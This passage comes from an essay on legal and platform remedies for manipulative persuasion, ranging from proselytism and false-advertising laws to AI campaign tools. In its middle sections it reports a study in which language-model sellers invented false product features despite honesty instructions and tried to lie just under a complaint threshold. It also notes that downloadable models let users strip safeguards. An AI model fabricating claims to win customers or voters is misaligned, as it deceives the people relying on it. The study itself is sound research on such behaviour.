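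By then the law had harmed many people. Kokkinakis himself had been arrested more than sixty times. According to figures he gave the court, police arrested Jehovah's Witnesses 4,400 times between 1975 and 1992, and courts convicted 208 of them. If those figures are right, fewer than 5% of arrests led to a conviction, so the law mostly burdened people no court had found guilty.

A later case shows that a narrower rule can work. In *Larissis v. Greece* (1998), the same court heard the case of three Pentecostal air force officers who had tried to convert airmen under their command, as well as civilians. It upheld their punishment for approaching the airmen, who couldn't easily walk away from a superior, but not for approaching the civilians. The judges could check rank without deciding how naive anyone was.

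Several Indian states prohibit conversion by force, fraud or "allurement". Orissa, now Odisha, passed such a law in 1967, and its definition of force included the threat of divine displeasure. The law could therefore cover a preacher who sincerely warned people about hell. In 1977, India's Supreme Court upheld this law and a similar one, ruling that the constitutional right to propagate a religion is a right to explain its beliefs, not to convert another person.

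Newer laws go further. Uttar Pradesh's 2021 law defines allurement to include offers of a better lifestyle or free education at a well-known religious school. People who want to convert must notify an official 60 days beforehand, and the police then look into their reasons. In court, the accused has to prove that the conversion was lawful. But under the law, returning to a previous religion doesn't count as conversion, so a Hindu group that offers gifts to win back recent converts to Christianity faces different rules from the church that converted them. In October 2025 the Supreme Court threw out a group of cases against Christians in the state and warned against using criminal law to harass innocent people.

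Exploiting people's poverty to convert them is wrong, and the churches' own 2011 code condemns it. But to enforce a ban that depends on whether someone was naive or tempted by a benefit, officials have to judge the listener's state of mind. If they dislike the new belief, they will find it easy to conclude that nobody could have adopted it freely.

### Why did honest advertisers ask for a law?

American advertisers had a better experience. In 1911 *Printers' Ink*, an advertising trade magazine, published a model law that would make it a crime to publish an untrue, deceptive or misleading statement of fact in an advertisement. The magazine's editor, John Romer, had asked the lawyer Harry Nims to draft it. Advertising clubs campaigned for the law, and many states adopted some version over the next decades. The clubs also set up "vigilance committees", which investigated complaints and usually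 asked the advertiser to stop before anyone went to court. The committees grew into the Better Business Bureaus.

The honest sellers were in much the same position as the honest hen campaign. Fake cures and worthless shares made the public distrust all advertising, and a seller who exaggerated could take customers from one who didn't. In *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), the US Supreme Court considered a company that had labelled underwear as wool when it contained as little as 10% wool. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote for the Court that such labels divert trade from makers who label their goods truthfully, which is the effect represented by g in the game.

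Self-interest also helped enforcement, because honest sellers could recognise a rival's false claim and had a reason to report it. American law now also lets businesses sue competitors over false advertising. The bill by Representative Julie Johnson would apply the same idea to elections by letting candidates sue over deceptive AI ads.

The analogy has limits. A laboratory can measure how much wool a vest contains, but nobody can measure how much hens matter. American courts also protect political speech far more strongly than commercial speech. A party that wins an election often gets to appoint the people who enforce the law, which a hosiery company doesn't get to do by outselling its rivals. Winning also matters less in business, where several honest sellers can all do well.

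The law didn't end misleading advertising, and prosecutions under the state laws were rare. Some advertisers probably supported it to avoid stricter regulation. Still, the episode suggests competitors will ask for a rule against deception if they expect it to bind everyone and protect their own trade.

### Can a penalty work without a judge of truth?

A platform that can't check what is true could still punish sellers whose customers complain. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market where language models wrote product listings. The models were given some of a product's real features, along with their rivals' listings, and could add further claims. Buyers preferred listings with more attractive features, which created an incentive to invent some.

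Telling the models to be honest mostly failed. Under competitive pressure, between 63% and 80% of the features they added were false even when they were told to be honest. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings, including a polite request, an ethical appeal and a checklist. Only a warning about the penalty for lying helped much, and only with two of the four models, lowering the false share to 48% for GPT-4.1 mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share was still 72% for Llama 3.3 and 81% for Gemma 3.

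Yang and colleagues' penalty uses only the rate of complaints, D, and the seller's current reputation, r, which runs from 0 to 1 and which buyers see as a rating of up to five stars. After each round, the seller's reputation falls by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

The threshold τ protects honest sellers. Even satisfied customers sometimes complain by mistake, so a platform that punished every complaint would punish everyone. It can estimate the rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers who get the fewest, then set τ somewhat higher. In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied customers complained and τ was 7.5%.

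The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty heavier for sellers with a good reputation, because buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully and the same lie therefore draws fewer complaints. With λ at about 3.6, each complaint above the threshold lowers a five-star seller's reputation 4.6 times as much as a no-star seller's. The last parameter, c, scales the whole penalty. If c is 1 and 17.5% of customers complain, a five-star seller loses 2.3 stars and a one-star seller loses about 0.9, before any recovery.

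A seller with a worse reputation gets fewer customers. Yang and colleagues found that the penalty protected buyers better than any alternative they tried. Honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with only 91% under a strong flat penalty with no threshold.

But the penalty alone hardly changed how much the sellers lied, and they didn't seem to connect their falling sales with their invented claims. Lying fell only when a seller whose rating had dropped also received a short note telling it to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider whatever might have reduced them. The note didn't mention honesty. When sellers kept the note in memory, the two together cut the false share by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. A general reminder sent at the same moments had no effect.

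This complicates the penalty calculation, which assumes that a manipulator responds to what it expects to lose. Human campaign managers probably do, but an AI that runs a campaign for them may need a note pointing out the connection, and a platform can't count on a manipulative campaign to install one. The sellers in the comparison of penalties all received the note, so the comparison doesn't show how well the penalty would protect buyers from sellers that didn't.

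A seller could also try to lie just enough to stay below the threshold. AI sellers told to do this lied too much and lost their reputation. A perfectly calculating seller could still mislead about 2.3% of buyers without penalty, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. The system fails when misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones.

Political persuasion may come close to that point. Voters may never learn that a campaign invented a farmer, whereas a customer eventually finds out that a "waterproof" coat leaks. Supporters of the rival campaign also have an incentive to complain about honest claims. If they raised an honest campaign's complaint rate from 5% to 17.5%, that campaign would lose as much reputation as the liar in the example. A platform could count only complaints that people on both sides endorse, as Community Notes does with corrections, but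 Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

### Can AI developers enforce their own rules?

AI companies already forbid some manipulation in their terms of use. OpenAI's 2025 usage policies ruled out political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. Anthropic used to forbid campaign content more broadly, but in 2025 it changed its policy to allow ordinary political work and prohibit deceptive uses and voter targeting. The hen campaign could therefore use Anthropic's model to draft a truthful leaflet, but not OpenAI's. If only scrupulous campaigns obey such terms, a rule against all campaigning increases manipulators' advantage over them.

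Developers also train their models to refuse, but three of the four newer models in the conspiracy experiments promoted the theories effectively, so a company's policy is a poor guide to what its model will do. In 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it monitors in its most capable models. But that same year, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks it tracks before release, choosing to address it through usage rules and investigations instead.

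AI companies may catch more manipulators than a court would, because they can see what their customers ask for. OpenAI has repeatedly reported closing accounts that ran covert influence campaigns. But the penalty is small if the customer can switch to another model. Suppose a campaign gains 7 voters by manipulating with the best commercial model and would gain 6 with a model whose weights anyone can download. If its account were closed, it would lose only 1 voter, so even certain detection wouldn't deter it.

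Downloadable models are persuasive enough to make a ban on manipulation hard to enforce. In the 2025 political experiments, the small model Llama 3.1 8B became about as persuasive as GPT-4o when a second model picked its most persuasive replies. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can remove its safeguards, and no company sees the conversations.

The law can reach further than terms of use because it can punish the person who uses the model. The European Commission says that an open-source licence doesn't exempt a system from the ban on manipulation, and it expects providers to build in safeguards against misuse they can reasonably foresee. But the authorities still have to find the user, which is hard if the posts are anonymous and come from abroad.

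### Could a ban silence the wrong side?

The main objection to a ban is that whoever defines manipulation can use the definition against their rivals. Even honest officials will investigate one side more often if they find the other side's claims more believable.

Suppose the penalty is 30 voters, and courts punish 25% of manipulators on average, which should be just enough to deter manipulation. But the party in power opposes the cage ban, and officials catch only 5% of manipulation on its side and 45% on the other. The campaign against the cage ban expects to lose 1.5 voters in penalties by manipulating and gains 7, so it manipulates. The campaign for the cage ban would expect to lose 13.5, so it stays honest. The manipulating campaign gets 57 voters and the honest one gets 33, before penalties. Without any law, both would have manipulated and got 40 each. An unevenly enforced ban on manipulation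 can therefore create the one-sided restraint it was supposed to prevent, and let the government choose which side has to be honest.

Narrow rules reduce this danger. Officials need far less discretion to decide whether a farmer exists, whether a candidate spoke certain words, or who paid for an account than to decide whether a message exploited someone's naivety. The proselytism laws went wrong mainly on questions like this last one.

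Even a rule against deliberate lies can be too broad, though. Ohio used to prohibit knowingly false statements about candidates. In 2010 Representative Steve Driehaus complained to the state's elections commission about an anti-abortion group, the Susan B. Anthony List, which planned a billboard accusing him of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. Whether he had done so depended on how one read the new health care law. The billboard's owner refused to post the ad after Driehaus's lawyers threatened legal action, and a panel of the commission found probable cause. Driehaus lost the election and dropped the complaint, so nobody ruled on the claim. A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2016, partly because anyone could use a weak complaint to tie up an opponent shortly before a vote. A ban on invented witnesses and faked recordings would leave fewer claims open to interpretation, and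 it could require complainants to show evidence before the accused has to answer.

Enforcing a ban equally takes more than neutral wording. The Greek law could in principle have restrained the Orthodox majority too, but police kept arresting Jehovah's Witnesses. An enforcement agency could publish how many complaints it receives and upholds against each side. Unequal numbers wouldn't prove bias, since one side may cheat more, so outsiders would also need to compare similar cases. They could submit test complaints that differ only in which campaign is accused.

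Independent courts are the most important protection, and they have sometimes acted quickly. Mendez blocked California's law 15 days after Newsom signed it, but Kokkinakis waited seven years after his visit to Kyriakaki for a court outside his own country to clear him. Courts that protect speakers well will also let some manipulators go, which lowers q. That seems worth accepting, because others can still expose a manipulator who escapes a fine, but a campaign can't answer at all if a court wrongly silences it.

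A narrow ban would leave a lot of manipulation legal, including misleading selections of true facts. Suppose a lone manipulator takes 12 voters, 4 of them by using invented people and faked recordings, and loses 5 to distrust. A ban that completely stopped those fabrications would still leave a gain of 8, more than the 5 lost. A defensive tool that halved the original gain would leave 6, which is also more than 5. Together, the ban and the tool would leave only 4, half of the remaining 8, and the manipulator would do better to be honest. Nobody has measured how much of the real gain comes from fabrications that a court could prove.
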